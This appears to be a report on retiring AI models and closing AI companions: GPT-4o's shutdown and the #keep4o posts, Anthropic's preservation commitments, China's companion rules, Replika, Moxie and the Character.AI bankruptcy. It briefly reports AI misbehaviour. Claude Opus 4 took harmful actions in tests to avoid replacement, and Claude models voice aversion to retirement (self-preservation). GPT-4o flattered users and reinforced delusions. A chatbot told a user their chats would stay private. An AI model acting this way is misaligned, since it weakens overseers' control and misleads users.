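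OpenAI also gave developers using the last two versions only three months' notice of the shutdown, although it promises six. The promise has an exception for safety and compliance, but Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) points out that OpenAI gave no reason for the shorter period in its notice. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum describing the shutdown as "without required notice" had drawn no replies by mid-November. The shutdown date was unchanged on November 26, according to Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026).

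OpenAI may have a safety reason that it prefers not to publish. But if a company can use an exception without mentioning it, customers cannot tell an exception from a broken promise. In August, OpenAI also said in the policy that it would give "as much notice as reasonably possible" in such cases, but it had removed that sentence by November.

The shorter notice period matters because replacing a model takes work. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna, which costs less per token (the unit of text that developers pay for) but reasons before answering by default. Digital Matters warns that this reasoning can slow replies, raise the total cost and break older plugins. Versions of GPT-4o that developers have trained further on their own examples will stop working on the same day, and OpenAI is closing its self-service tool for making new ones. The final weeks of notice fall over Christmas and New Year.

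### Why the contract counted for more than the attachment

Still, three months is six times what ChatGPT subscribers got, partly for a technical reason. When a model that a developer uses disappears, requests to it fail and the developer's product may stop working for customers. In ChatGPT, a newer model answers instead, so the company's usual measures show no failure, even if a user is grieving.

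The commercial explanation seems more important. A business choosing a supplier wants to know how long a model will last and can go elsewhere if it dislikes the answer, so OpenAI gains something by publishing a minimum. Somebody attached to GPT-4o can cancel their subscription, but no competitor sells GPT-4o, so canceling means losing the model they want to keep. Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026), in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, found a similar imbalance in interviews with 20 users of AI companions, who bore the consequences of changes they could not control.

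Protest did not prevent GPT-4o's retirement, but OpenAI tells developers that in some cases they may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by paying for dedicated computing capacity. It invites them to contact its sales team.

This arrangement has the priorities partly backwards. A company with engineers can test a replacement and switch to it, but someone attached to the model has no comparable option. Longer notice would not have let them keep it, though.

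### What the Keep4o posts contain

People who wanted the model back organized under the hashtag #keep4o. Wu collected 61,846 public X posts that used the hashtag between August 2025 and March 2026, excluding replies, reposts and quote posts. The posts came from 6,270 accounts and were in 38 languages. Posting peaked after the August removal and reached a higher peak around the February retirement.

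Wu defined each category and had GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the disputed model, sort the posts. About 93% were clear enough to classify, and 22,879 of those gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing a change to it. A post could count under two reasons, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Reason | Share of posts giving a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or an ongoing relationship | 36.7% |
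| The style and quality of its answers | 30.6% |
| Users' rights, including information and choice | 29.2% |
| No adequate replacement | 28.2% |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25.2% |
| Personal help with work, study and other activities, and shared history | 11.4% |

Attachment was the most common reason, though most posts that gave a reason did not mention it. Work was the least common, and the 11.4% figure for it is probably too high, because the category also includes shared history with the model, and nearly two-thirds of the posts in it also cited trust or a relationship.

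Wu separately counted 27,560 posts that made a demand. Of these, 46% wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, 42% wanted access to GPT-4o, 20% wanted more control over which model they used, and about 1% wanted compensation or similar redress. Only 3.5% asked for long-term preservation or a way to run the model independently, which is a little surprising because only a copy of the weights would have put the model beyond OpenAI's control. Most people seem to have wanted OpenAI to keep running it.

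The exact percentages are provisional. One person recoded 200 of the posts by reason, and Wu compared the results with the majority classification from five AI models. Agreement was moderate, at 0.62 for attachment, 0.59 for rights and 0.52 for personal help, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Wu had not yet run the same tests on the demands.

A larger problem is that people who post under a campaign's hashtag may not be typical users. The average account in Wu's sample wrote almost ten posts, so a few persistent campaigners could shift the totals considerably. People who moved happily to GPT-5 had no reason to join in, and neither did people who missed GPT-4o but were embarrassed to say so. Wu takes the fact that only 2.3% of posts were mainly about alternatives as a sign that users doubted the model could be replaced. That may be true, but people looking for an alternative are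 also unlikely to post under a hashtag for keeping 4o.

Readers also cannot tell from the posts whether the model was good for the people who wrote them. Wu cites an earlier study of the August protest, in which Lai discussed both dependence on GPT-4o as a tool and attachment to it, and likened losing it to a bereavement. People can grieve for something whether it was helping or harming them.

### The case for retiring a popular model

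Some people inside and outside OpenAI thought GPT-4o was bad for its users. According to VentureBeat, one critic, Terre, believed its training had left it especially prone to flattering people, mirroring their emotions and reinforcing delusions. On this view, the campaign to save GPT-4o was part of the evidence, because it showed that the model had become so good at pleasing people that they fought its retirement.

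Users' loyalty to GPT-4o does not show whether it helped them, because people would fight just as hard for a model that did as for one that didn't. Users of home-built insulin systems were fiercely loyal to their old pumps, and a randomized trial later showed that the software they ran worked well. Finding out whether GPT-4o helped people requires measuring their outcomes, and nobody ran a comparable trial on those who relied on it.

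But the April update shows why users' approval should count for less here than a looper's approval, which a glucose sensor could confirm. OpenAI had already seen people approve of a version that was telling them what they wanted to hear. If a chatbot has persuaded someone of something false, that person is badly placed to judge whether the chatbot is good for them.

Families have also sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, contributed to their relatives' suicides. Allegations are not findings, and a death can have many causes, but harm of this kind would justify removing a model quickly, however many people liked it.

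OpenAI's own conduct weakens the safety case. The company said that GPT-5 reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o, yet it brought GPT-4o back within the same month and sold access to it for six more months. When it retired the model, it cited low use and better replacements and did not mention harm. It then left GPT-4o in the API for another eleven months, where other companies could build chatbots on it. OpenAI could argue that the danger lay in long, personal conversations on ChatGPT and that the API mostly serves other purposes, but it didn't make that argument in its announcement.

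Cost is a more ordinary reason, and probably a real one. Anthropic reports that the cost and complexity of serving models grow roughly in proportion to their number, so each old model uses machines and staff time that could go to a new one. A model that 0.1% of users choose is an obvious candidate for removal. But customers could cover the cost of keeping it. If OpenAI can sell a developer dedicated capacity for a retired model, it could at least have told GPT-4o's users what it would cost to keep theirs.

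User loyalty should not delay the removal of a model that its provider believes is acutely dangerous. It would have been absurd to keep the flattering April version of GPT-4o running for six months so that people could get used to losing it. Loyalty is also a poor reason to keep a model that causes slower harm, such as growing dependence, but the provider should withdraw it carefully because the most attached users may be both the most at risk from the model and the most hurt by a sudden withdrawal. A provider could close the model to new users first, tell existing users why it is being withdrawn, and give them several months' notice and somewhere to get help. OpenAI closed GPT-4o to free users first, gave the rest fifteen days' notice, and did not make clear how much safety had to do with the decision.

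### What Anthropic keeps

Anthropic has made more explicit promises about retired models. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits it to keeping the weights of every publicly released model, and of models used significantly in-house from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic also promised to interview each model before retirement and record any preferences that came up, though it did not promise to act on them.

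Anthropic reasoned that users may value a particular model even when a newer one is more capable, and that researchers want to compare old models with new ones. It also cited fictional test scenarios in which Claude Opus 4 sometimes took harmful actions to avoid being replaced. Anthropic also thinks it possible, though speculative, that models have interests of their own.

The most substantial result so far is Anthropic's handling of Claude Opus 3, which it retired on January 5, 2026, but kept available to all paying users of its chatbot and to developers on request, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic also started a newsletter for essays written by the model, because the retirement interview had included a request for something similar. It chose Opus 3 partly because many users loved it, whereas Terre treated GPT-4o's popularity as a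 symptom. The decision was much easier because Anthropic had considered Opus 3 its best-aligned model when it came out.

The company has not promised to do the same for other models, and mostly it hasn't. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists six more that it retired between February and August 2026, and any request to them now fails. Anthropic is due to retire Claude Opus 4.5 on January 22, 2027, after 60 days' notice, the minimum it currently promises developers. In an older version of the page, it promised at least six months. Anthropic now publishes the earliest possible retirement date for each current model, so customers can plan more than 60 days ahead. For its newest model, that date is November 9, 2027.

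Some critics think the interviews and the newsletter don't address the main problem. Fiora Starlight (2026) objects to retirement itself in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, on the grounds that many Claude models, especially older ones, express a strong aversion to it. Anthropic concedes that a model's answers about retirement can depend on the context of the interview. Even if those answers are reliable, they don't settle what the company owes to the people who used the model.

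Preserving the weights does not give those people continued access to the model. The weights are a very large file. Before anyone can talk to the model, somebody has to load them onto suitable hardware, add the software, instructions and filters that made up the product, and accept requests from the public. Only Anthropic can decide to do that. A user who misses Claude Opus 4 can't download it, pay another company to run it, or require Anthropic to switch it back on.

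Keeping the file is still better than deleting it, since deletion would permanently rule out a return. Anthropic says it hopes to make past models publicly available again someday, and cheaper computing could make that realistic. OpenAI made no similar commitment when it announced GPT-4o's retirement. But Anthropic guarantees preservation only for as long as the company exists. If it failed, its users would have to rely on someone else having a copy, and the commitment doesn't provide for that.

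## AI companions altered or closed under regulatory pressure

Regulators can also hold update authority, although none told OpenAI to withdraw GPT-4o. They can order a provider to change or stop a service, and providers sometimes make changes because they expect such an order. Either can affect AI companions, which are chatbots that people use as a friend, relative or partner. It is often hard to tell afterwards how much of the decision to change or close a companion was the regulator's.

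### Replika in February 2023

Replika is a companion app made by the American company Luka. On February 2, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing the personal data of users in Italy. The authority thought the app put children and emotionally fragile people at risk, and Luka had no real way of checking users' ages. That month Luka removed erotic role-play for users everywhere, without announcing it first. Users could still talk to the character they knew, but it now refused a kind of intimacy that had been part of the relationship. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026), a study of how relationships with chatbots end, reports that users described their companions as "cold," "hollow" and "lobotomized."

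Whether Italy caused the change is disputed. The timing suggests it did, but the order concerned personal data in one country and did not require Luka to remove a feature worldwide. Luka's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, said that Replika had never been meant for erotic conversation, which was hard to reconcile with the company's suggestive advertising. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of 30 changes to AI companions, attributes the removal to outside regulatory or legal pressure. However, it classifies each change by the reasons that companies gave or journalists reported, so its label is not independent evidence of the cause. I think it would be too strong to call Italy the sole cause. The order probably made a sexual product with weak age checks look much riskier to its owner, and Luka then chose how to respond.

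In late March, Luka let users who had joined before February 1 return to the January 30 version. Newer users did not get this option. So Luka could still offer the old version to existing customers, at least outside Italy, and those customers had gone about seven weeks without it.

### What China's rules require

China has gone much further than Italy by writing rules specifically for companions. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies published the Interim Measures on humanlike AI interaction on April 10, 2026, and the rules took effect on July 15. They cover services that imitate a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating to provide sustained emotional interaction. Customer service bots, work assistants and teaching tools are exempt unless they provide that kind of interaction. The Cyberspace Administration's December draft (国家互联网信息办公室, 2025)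 had defined the services by "emotional interaction," without the word "sustained."

Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains providers' duties article by article. Providers may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors, or cater to users so much that the users become dependent. After every two hours of continuous use, they must remind people how long they have been talking. They must also contact a guardian or emergency contact if someone's life seems to be in danger. They must assess a service's safety and report to the provincial authorities before launching it, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

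The maximum fine, even when someone has come to harm, is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), a trivial sum for ByteDance or Alibaba. But if a provider refuses to fix a problem, or the violation is serious, the authorities can also order it to stop the service.

According to Latham & Watkins' summary, Article 20 requires a provider to give users advance notice when it closes a service, or to publish a notice promptly if it cannot. The full Japanese translation by the Tokyo law firm シティユーワ法律事務所, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), contains the same rule but no minimum notice period, so a provider could apparently comply by telling users the day before.

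Article 16 lets users copy or delete their chat logs. The Measures do not require a provider to keep a character running or to help users move it elsewhere. A company can therefore close a companion service to avoid the regulator's conditions, and the regulator cannot stop it.

### The closures of July 2026

Several large Chinese companies closed their AI companions. ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao, and Alibaba's, Qwen, had let users create "agents," ranging from tutors to companions with fixed personalities. Chen (2026) reported in *Are we human?* that ByteDance told Doubao users on the evening of Friday, July 3, that the feature would end on July 15. Some Chinese outlets covered the notice on July 4 and gave that as its date.

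Reports also differ on what would happen to the data. *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) repeats a Chinese news site's claim that ByteDance would permanently delete everything on October 15. According to ByteDance's notice, users could view and save their characters' settings and conversations until that date. After that, the company would handle the data under its privacy policy, and nobody could see or recover it in the app. The notice did not promise that ByteDance would delete its own copy.

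Alibaba announced on Saturday, July 4, that it would close its agents. It set July 15 as the closing date for agents in general, but July 10 for humanlike and user-made agents, the ones people were most likely to be attached to. Many reports give only the later date. The Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报 reported in *豆包、千问：7月15日，智能体功能将下线* (2026) that Alibaba advised people to copy, screenshot or export their conversations before the closure, when they would lose access. July 10 was five days before users gained the legal right to copy their chat logs.

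Tencent had already taken down a similar feature in its Yuanbao chatbot on June 30, according to 宋 and 温 (2026) in *AI拟人化新规正式落地，智能体告别“野蛮生长”*, an article for the business news site 每经网. The article does not mention a notice period or export terms.

Tencent treated users of Yuanqi, a separate platform for building agents, more generously. It announced on October 8 that Yuanqi would close on November 9, and it stopped people from creating new agents on October 29, according to *腾讯元器将于 11 月 9 日停止服务，所创建智能体将不再可用* (杨, 2026). Users could export settings, workflows and conversations until January 9, 2027. Tencent also offered refunds for unused credit and directed users to two similar products, according to *腾讯元器停止服务，明年 1 月起不再受理数据导出申请* (杨, 2026), published the day Yuanqi closed.

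| Service | Users told | Closed | Notice | Access to old conversations afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao agents | July 3 | July 15 | 12 days | Until October 15 |
| Qwen, humanlike and user-made agents | July 4 | July 10 | 6 days | None |
| Qwen, other agents | July 4 | July 15 | 11 days | None |
| Yuanbao agents | Not given | June 30 | Not given | Not given |
| Yuanqi platform | October 8 | November 9 | 32 days | Export until January 9, 2027 |

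Yuanqi's customers could connect their agents to other software and publish them to customer service accounts, so many probably ran businesses. As with GPT-4o, people who built something on a model got more time than people who talked to one.

The companies behind Doubao and Qwen, not the government, were responsible for the short notice to users. Both had the final rules on April 10, 84 days before ByteDance told its users anything. They may have spent much of that time deciding what to do, but they could have warned users in May that custom characters might have to be removed.

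ByteDance told Doubao users that they could create new characters in Maoxiang, another of its apps, but it did not offer to move the old ones. 程 (2026), in *告别“赛博恋人”？*, a Beijing newspaper report, quotes one user who had spent nearly a year with Doubao and found it very good at comforting people, and another who was heartbroken. 程 also found a complaint about a different app from someone who claimed to be a minor and had paid to unlock a custom companion. According to the complaint, the app entered a "compliance adjustment" without warning, kept forcing changes to the character, and had no customer service that the user could find. Nobody has verified the complaint. If it is accurate, the rule worked as intended by ending a virtual relationship with a child, but the company handled the ending badly.

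### Compliance, cost or product strategy

ByteDance cited "product function adjustments" and Alibaba cited upgrades and maintenance; neither blamed the rules. Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, told 宋 and 温 that the real reasons were the high cost of compliance and uncertainty about what the rules covered. People disagree about what counts as emotional interaction, and a company that cannot tell which characters the rules cover may prefer to remove them all.

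User-made characters were especially difficult to handle because each could be a different sort of companion. Zhu Keli, who heads a private research institute, argued in 程's report that platforms could not review so many of them in advance. In *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* (2026), an article in China's science and technology daily (科技日报), Sang Jitao of Beijing Jiaotong University points to the agents' long-term memory and fixed roles. These features let an agent seem like the same companion from day to day, and they also brought it within the scope of the rules.

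There was also a commercial case for closing the feature. The internet commentator Liu Dingding told Ma and Zhang that the companies might want to spend less on products with little commercial promise. Doubao had begun charging for some features at the end of June, with an emphasis on office work. Free companion characters cost money to run and would now need safety assessments too.

The rules almost certainly determined the timing. Three competitors closed similar features within about two weeks, and two of them set the closure for the day the rules took effect. But the rules did not ban companions for adults, and ByteDance was still willing to offer them through Maoxiang. Zhu calls this risk isolation, in which a company moves companions out of its main chatbot into a separate app with its own reviews and protections for minors. By Zhu's account, the government made the old arrangement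 more expensive, and each company decided whether keeping its users' characters was worth the extra cost.

The authorities had also shown they would enforce rules on agents. In June, Shanghai's internet regulator reported that a campaign had removed more than 14,000 agents that broke existing rules, including some that offered gambling and others that generated fake nudes. Most people's companions did neither, but they ran on the same sort of feature.

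### What happens to people who lose a companion

Researchers have mostly studied these losses through what people write online. De Freitas and colleagues examined Replika's removal of erotic role-play. According to Do and colleagues' summary of the findings, users could feel that their companion was no longer the same individual, mourn it, and suffer worse mental health, although they could still talk to it. Changes to a companion can therefore harm people even when the provider keeps the service running.

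Soulmate, another companion app, shut down completely later in 2023 after changes in the organization behind it, apparently without any regulator's involvement. Around the time of the closure, Jaime Banks collected 58 users' written answers to open-ended questions. Most experienced the closure as a complex emotional loss, often describing it as a real or metaphorical death, and tried to recreate their companion on another service. Some users held digital funerals. A self-selected sample of 58 people can't establish how common such grief was, but their accounts show that it could be serious.

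Poonsiriwong and colleagues looked at a wider range of endings. They collected 307,717 posts, excluding deleted and empty ones, from five Reddit communities about relationships with AI. Two of the researchers read a random sample of 500 and found that 50 discussed the end or disruption of a relationship with a companion. That 10% includes posts about people leaving by choice, so it doesn't measure how often companies take companions away.

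They then used a language model to find more such posts and analyzed the accounts by hand. People who saw the companion as very human tended to grieve intensely. Those who thought a change might be reversible could get stuck trying to fix it, while those who had ended the relationship themselves showed more closure. The last finding does not prove that control over the ending helps, since people who chose to leave may already have been more ready to do so.

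### Distress in the first two weeks

Do and colleagues provide the broadest numbers, covering 30 disruptions on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. Safety or regulatory compliance was a reason for 15 of them, commercial or organizational trouble for 11, and product development for five (one disruption had two reasons). In 20 cases, the company did not adequately explain the change beforehand. In 22, it gave users no practical help, such as a way to export conversations or keep using the old version temporarily.

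The researchers could fix a start date and find enough Reddit discussion for 19 of the events. They gathered about 7.1 million posts and comments from 44 communities, covering the 90 days before each change and the 14 days after it. They used software to classify each post and comment for signs of anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness and suicidal thinking, and a word list to measure grief. They then compared what people wrote after each change with the earlier trend, using three unrelated communities, such as one about movies, to account for other events at the time.

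After an average disruption, the odds of a post expressing anxiety rose by 10.1%, stress by 5.8% and suicidal thinking by 11.5%. These increases are relative, so if 1% of posts had shown signs of suicidal thinking before, an 11.5% rise in the odds would bring that to about 1.1%. The estimate for suicidal thinking is imprecise, with a 95% range from roughly a 1% fall to a 25% rise.

The odds of suicidal expression rose a further 45.6% when a company took away something that sustained the relationship, such as the model itself or permission to talk romantically, compared with other disruptions. The odds of loneliness rose a further 49.2% when the company gave no practical help, compared with when it did. Both comparisons rest on few events, because only eight of the full set of 30 left the relationship's main supports in place and only eight came with practical help.

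Some of the distress seems to fade quickly. Stress declined by about 0.4% a day relative to its earlier trend, and at that rate the initial jump would disappear after about 15 days. The extra loneliness among people who got no help would disappear after about ten. The researchers did not find a comparable decline in suicidal expression. Some of the apparent fading on Reddit may also have occurred because some of the unhappiest people stopped posting in a community about a companion they no longer had.

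None of this establishes lasting harm. The researchers counted what people wrote in public and stopped after two weeks. They did not diagnose anyone or follow individuals. Except where people had lost access altogether, they generally included only changes that users had visibly objected to, so their average overstates the disruption from a typical update. But two weeks is long enough for someone in crisis to come to serious harm, so a provider should not dismiss the distress because it may be brief.

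Distress at losing a companion also does not show that the loss was bad for someone in the long run. Poonsiriwong and colleagues quote a married man who deleted his companion app because he was spending more and more time in its imaginary world. He felt "empty" and "broken" afterwards. He may still have made the right decision, but researchers could not determine that from a study that ended after 14 days.

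### When a rule against dependence takes effect

Chinese officials had reasons to worry about AI companions. A 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors found that over 20% "only wanted to chat with AI," according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). A newspaper commentary by 董 (2026), *给AI的“人情味”划条红线*, cites a survey of more than 40,000 pupils in Wenzhou, which found that excessive AI use had disrupted the normal lives of about 13% of them. The Wenzhou survey concerned AI in general, so it does not show how much of the disruption came from companions.

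When a rule against unhealthy dependence takes effect, it hurts dependent users more than occasional ones. Someone who relied on a custom character every evening may lose their main source of comfort. If an app makes another 1,000 people dependent each month, delaying the rule for a year means it will hurt 12,000 more people. A regulator can stop that growth by closing the feature to new users, which takes nothing away from existing ones. It then has to decide what to do about the people already attached.

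Immediate removal is easiest to justify when a companion is acutely dangerous, such as when it encourages self-harm or has sexual conversations with children. Under the Chinese rules, providers must restrict or suspend a service when they find a major safety risk. Slow-growing dependence is a weaker reason for haste, because a few more weeks would do little extra harm. Even a justified removal can be very painful for users. Some minors called it "absolute hell" when Character.AI barred them from open-ended chat.

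Phased withdrawal gives people time to save conversations, say goodbye and find help. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, cited by Do and colleagues, warning people before ending an immersive AI interaction reduced their feelings of loss, especially if they were strongly attached. When Soulmate closed, however, its users still grieved despite about a week's notice. Do and colleagues found no clear link between poor communication and distress at the start of a disruption, but signs of depression then grew faster where companies had communicated badly.

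The objection to phasing out a companion gradually is that the harm continues in the meantime, and some people may use the companion more intensely when they know it is about to go. A long phase-out can also sustain users' hope that protest will reverse the decision. OpenAI encouraged that hope when it restored GPT-4o, which it later withdrew again. If people who think a loss is reversible keep trying to undo it, providers should set a firm end date and keep to it.

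Exempting existing users, as Luka eventually did, avoids most of the immediate distress, but it leaves the most dependent people without the protection the rule was meant to give them. The provider also has to maintain an old version for a shrinking group, and if it knows the cutoff date in advance, it has a reason to sign up as many people as possible first. The sign-up date is also a poor guide to who is at risk. Replika's exemption applied equally to contented and desperate adults who had joined in January.

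A regulator could try to identify vulnerable users more precisely. In the journal article *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, 董 and 汪 (2026) criticize the Chinese measures for relying on a single standard of vulnerability and propose also considering people's mental state. This would cover adults in crisis, whom an age limit misses. But companies would have to judge their users' mental health from private conversations, and might then take companions away from the people likely to suffer most from losing them.

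Age is a clearer criterion, and a regulator can reasonably refuse to exempt children from a ban on virtual partners while still requiring notice and support. For adults, an exemption seems the better default when the only concern is dependence. The distress of losing a companion is reasonably well documented, but none of these studies shows that adults were better off months after a company removed their companion. A regulator that wants to end the exemption later could ask the provider to follow consenting users for a year, including some who leave voluntarily, and publish the results.

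## When the company behind an AI product runs out of money

A provider that runs out of money may have no choice but to close its product, whereas ByteDance and Alibaba chose to close their companion characters and carried on with other products. The provider also has to decide what happens to its users just as it is losing the staff and cash to help them. Embodied, which made a talking robot for children, used its last weeks to let owners run the robot themselves. Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI, is trying to sell the whole service, including its users' conversations.

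### Moxie's last update

Embodied, of Pasadena, California, sold its robot, Moxie, for about $800. Moxie depended on Embodied's servers to hold a conversation. It sent them what a child said, and they used hosted language models to produce a reply. In early December 2024, Embodied told customers that an investor had pulled out of a funding round, that the company was closing, and that the robots would stop working, probably within days. Most customers would not get a refund.

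Later that month the company announced that former members of its technical staff were writing OpenMoxie, free software that owners could install on a home computer to replace Embodied's servers and keep their robots working.

The software alone would have been useless, because a Moxie connected only to Embodied's servers and its owner couldn't change that. Embodied therefore had to send the robots one more update, which let them connect to any server the owner chose. It had to do this before shutting down its own servers, because they delivered the updates. Otherwise, owners would have needed a security flaw to gain access, as the insulin pump users did. Robots left uncharged that month presumably never got the update.

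Owners who got the update took over nearly all of Embodied's control over the robot. They can change what it talks about, stay on a version they like, and keep it running for as long as the hardware lasts. They also became responsible for setting up the server, keeping it running and fixing it when it breaks. In the usual setup, the owner also pays OpenAI for a hosted model, so the robot still depends on an outside company. When OpenAI retires that model, a parent or a volunteer has to pick another and check that it is suitable for a child.

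Nobody seems to know how many Moxies still work. Owners run their own servers, so no company has a list of working robots. OpenMoxie shows that a closed product can keep working after its maker fails, but not that most families got their robot back. To get it working again, a family had to hear about OpenMoxie in time and know someone comfortable installing server software.

### Character.AI's losses

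Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, many of them written by other users. Character Technologies, the company behind it, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, and estimated its assets and its liabilities at $50 million to $100 million each, according to *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million*, a Reuters report published by KSL. The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

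Estimates of how many people use the service differ. The US Trustee, the part of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcies, told the court that 12 million people a month were using it, typically for two hours a day, as Smalley (2026) reported in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*. A group of state attorneys general put the number at more than 20 million in a court notice that Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes. The Trustee presented the lower figure as current, and the states' figure may be older. If 12 million is right, the company was losing about 70 cents a month on each active user. Even so, a modest price rise might not close that gap, because people who use a chatbot for free often leave when it starts to charge.

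Before filing, Character.ai approached 28 potential buyers and received one offer, which it could not use. Its banker said lawsuits and regulators had deterred bidders (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers*). Families had accused the chatbots of pushing teenagers toward self-harm and suicide, and the company had settled several of their lawsuits earlier in the year.

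Disney was willing to pay $20 million for a permanent, nonexclusive license to some of the technology, but it didn't want the app. The license would let Disney use a copy of the technology while somebody else owned and used the original. If nobody offered to keep the app running, the company behind the app planned to wind it down. For a month after the filing, people who talked to a character every evening had no assurance that the service would last into the new year.

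### From $10 million to more than $32 million

The offer came from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed on November 13. Character Technologies chose it as the opening bidder for the app the next day, which was the deadline for naming one. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that Character Technologies asked the court to keep the buyer's financial backer secret, arguing that disclosure could reveal the backer's investment strategy. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Judge Brendan Shannon approved the opening bid only on condition that the company name the backer. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

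Bankruptcy lawyers call an opening bidder a stalking horse. The bidder sets a minimum price with its offer and usually gets a fee in return if somebody else wins. Under the rules the court approved on November 4, Disney would get $700,000 if it lost, and a rival had to offer at least $21.7 million for the same assets, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules*. Smirks and Pangs would get $350,000 if it lost.

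News reports give three different prices for the app, and all of them are right:

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $10 million | The cash in Smirks and Pangs' opening bid in November. It also agreed to take on certain debts. |
| $24.7 million | The cash in its winning bid after the auction in December |
| Over $32 million | The whole winning bid, including at least $7.3 million in forms other than cash |

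Disney's separate $20 million pays only for its license. Character.ai announced both winners on December 2 in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Another bidder, Immersive Holdings, will get the app if the sale to Smirks and Pangs falls through.

Neither sale is final until the judge approves it. The court moved the hearing from December 3 and 4 to December 7 and 8. The decision was still pending on December 6, according to Faisal (2026) in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*. The company expects to complete both sales around December 31 if the judge approves them.

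### Who runs the service during Chapter 11

Character Technologies filed under Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code, which lets a company keep operating while a court supervises how it deals with its debts. The company becomes a "debtor in possession", meaning its managers stay in charge. They need the judge's approval for anything outside the ordinary course of business, such as selling the app, but not for routine decisions, which presumably include changing a model or a safety filter. The company could therefore still alter characters without asking users, as it could before the filing.

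The court decides who holds update authority next. In principle this gives users a chance to be heard that they never have when a solvent company sells itself privately, but in this case the chance was narrow. The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), published on November 5, gave people until November 18 to file written objections to the sale, with specific reasons, at a court in Wilmington. Smirks and Pangs signed its contract on November 16, so anyone who waited to see what the buyer had agreed to had two days left. After the auction, people could object to how the company had run it or to changes in the contract, but they could no longer raise new objections to Smirks and Pangs itself, because it had been an approved opening bidder.

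The company had a good reason to hurry. At its stated rate of loss, it would lose another $21 million to $24 million between filing for bankruptcy and completing the sale, nearly as much as the buyer is paying in cash. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, argues that the court should still pause the sale of the data and models until it knows how the company built them, since the company may have had no right to some of the data it used. That fair question will be much harder to answer once the models belong to a new owner. But somebody would have to pay for the delay, and if nobody did, the pause could lead to the closure the sale was meant to avoid.

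### What "free and clear" means

The company is asking to sell its assets "free and clear" of other people's claims on them. A lender with a claim on the servers, for example, gets a claim on the sale money instead, and the buyer gets the servers without the debt. Few people would buy a bankrupt business if those claims came with it.

For users, the important claims concern past harm. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the signed contract requires a court order stating that the buyer is not liable for "any user interactions" before the sale closes. If the judge grants it, a family whose child was hurt in 2025 could seek money from what is left of the old company but not from the new owner, even though the new owner will have the same app and models.

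The buyer still has to obey the law after such an order, so whoever runs the app in 2027 must follow that year's rules for companion chatbots. Jimerson Firm's *Free and Clear Does Not Mean Free of Every Obligation* (2026) explains that data needs particular care because its value lies in using it. Privacy policies, contracts and regulations can limit what a buyer may do with the contents of a database, even if it owns the database outright.

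### When a bankrupt company may sell personal data

Federal bankruptcy law, in *11 U.S.C. § 363 Use, Sale, Or Lease of Property*, restricts the sale of personal data if a company has told customers that it will not pass their personal information to outsiders and that policy is in force on the day the company files for bankruptcy. The company can then sell the information only if the sale is consistent with the policy, or if the court approves it after a hearing and the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman.

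This rule protects people only as far as the company had already promised to. A company whose policy never mentions the subject, or reserves the right to sell everything, can sell more easily than one that made a clear promise. Users rarely read the policy closely enough to know which kind they have agreed to.

Character Technologies argued that its policy already allowed the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The US Trustee called the policy "ambiguous" and pointed out that the product gave users a very different impression. When someone asked a character whether their conversations were private, it replied, "I won't share anything from our conversation unless you give the okay." It seems unfair to hold users to a policy that few of them read while letting the company disown what its product told them directly. The company could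 answer that a chatbot's improvised reply isn't company policy, but it built a product that people confide in.

An ombudsman in such a case is an independent privacy expert who studies a proposed sale and advises the judge, but cannot block it. The Trustee asked for one on October 27. Three days later the judge encouraged the company to consider the request but did not require it to agree. By the end of November the court had ordered an appointment, according to an announcement by North Carolina's attorney general reported in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026). The ombudsman is to review any sale involving accounts, chats, AI assets or the operation of the platform. The order came at most 38 days before the hearing, and probably far fewer.

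### What happened to 23andMe's customers

The closest precedent is 23andMe, a genetic-testing company with about 13 million customers that was sold in bankruptcy in 2025. The ruling that approved the sale, *In re 23andMe Holding Co* (US Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri), shows what an ombudsman can and can't achieve.

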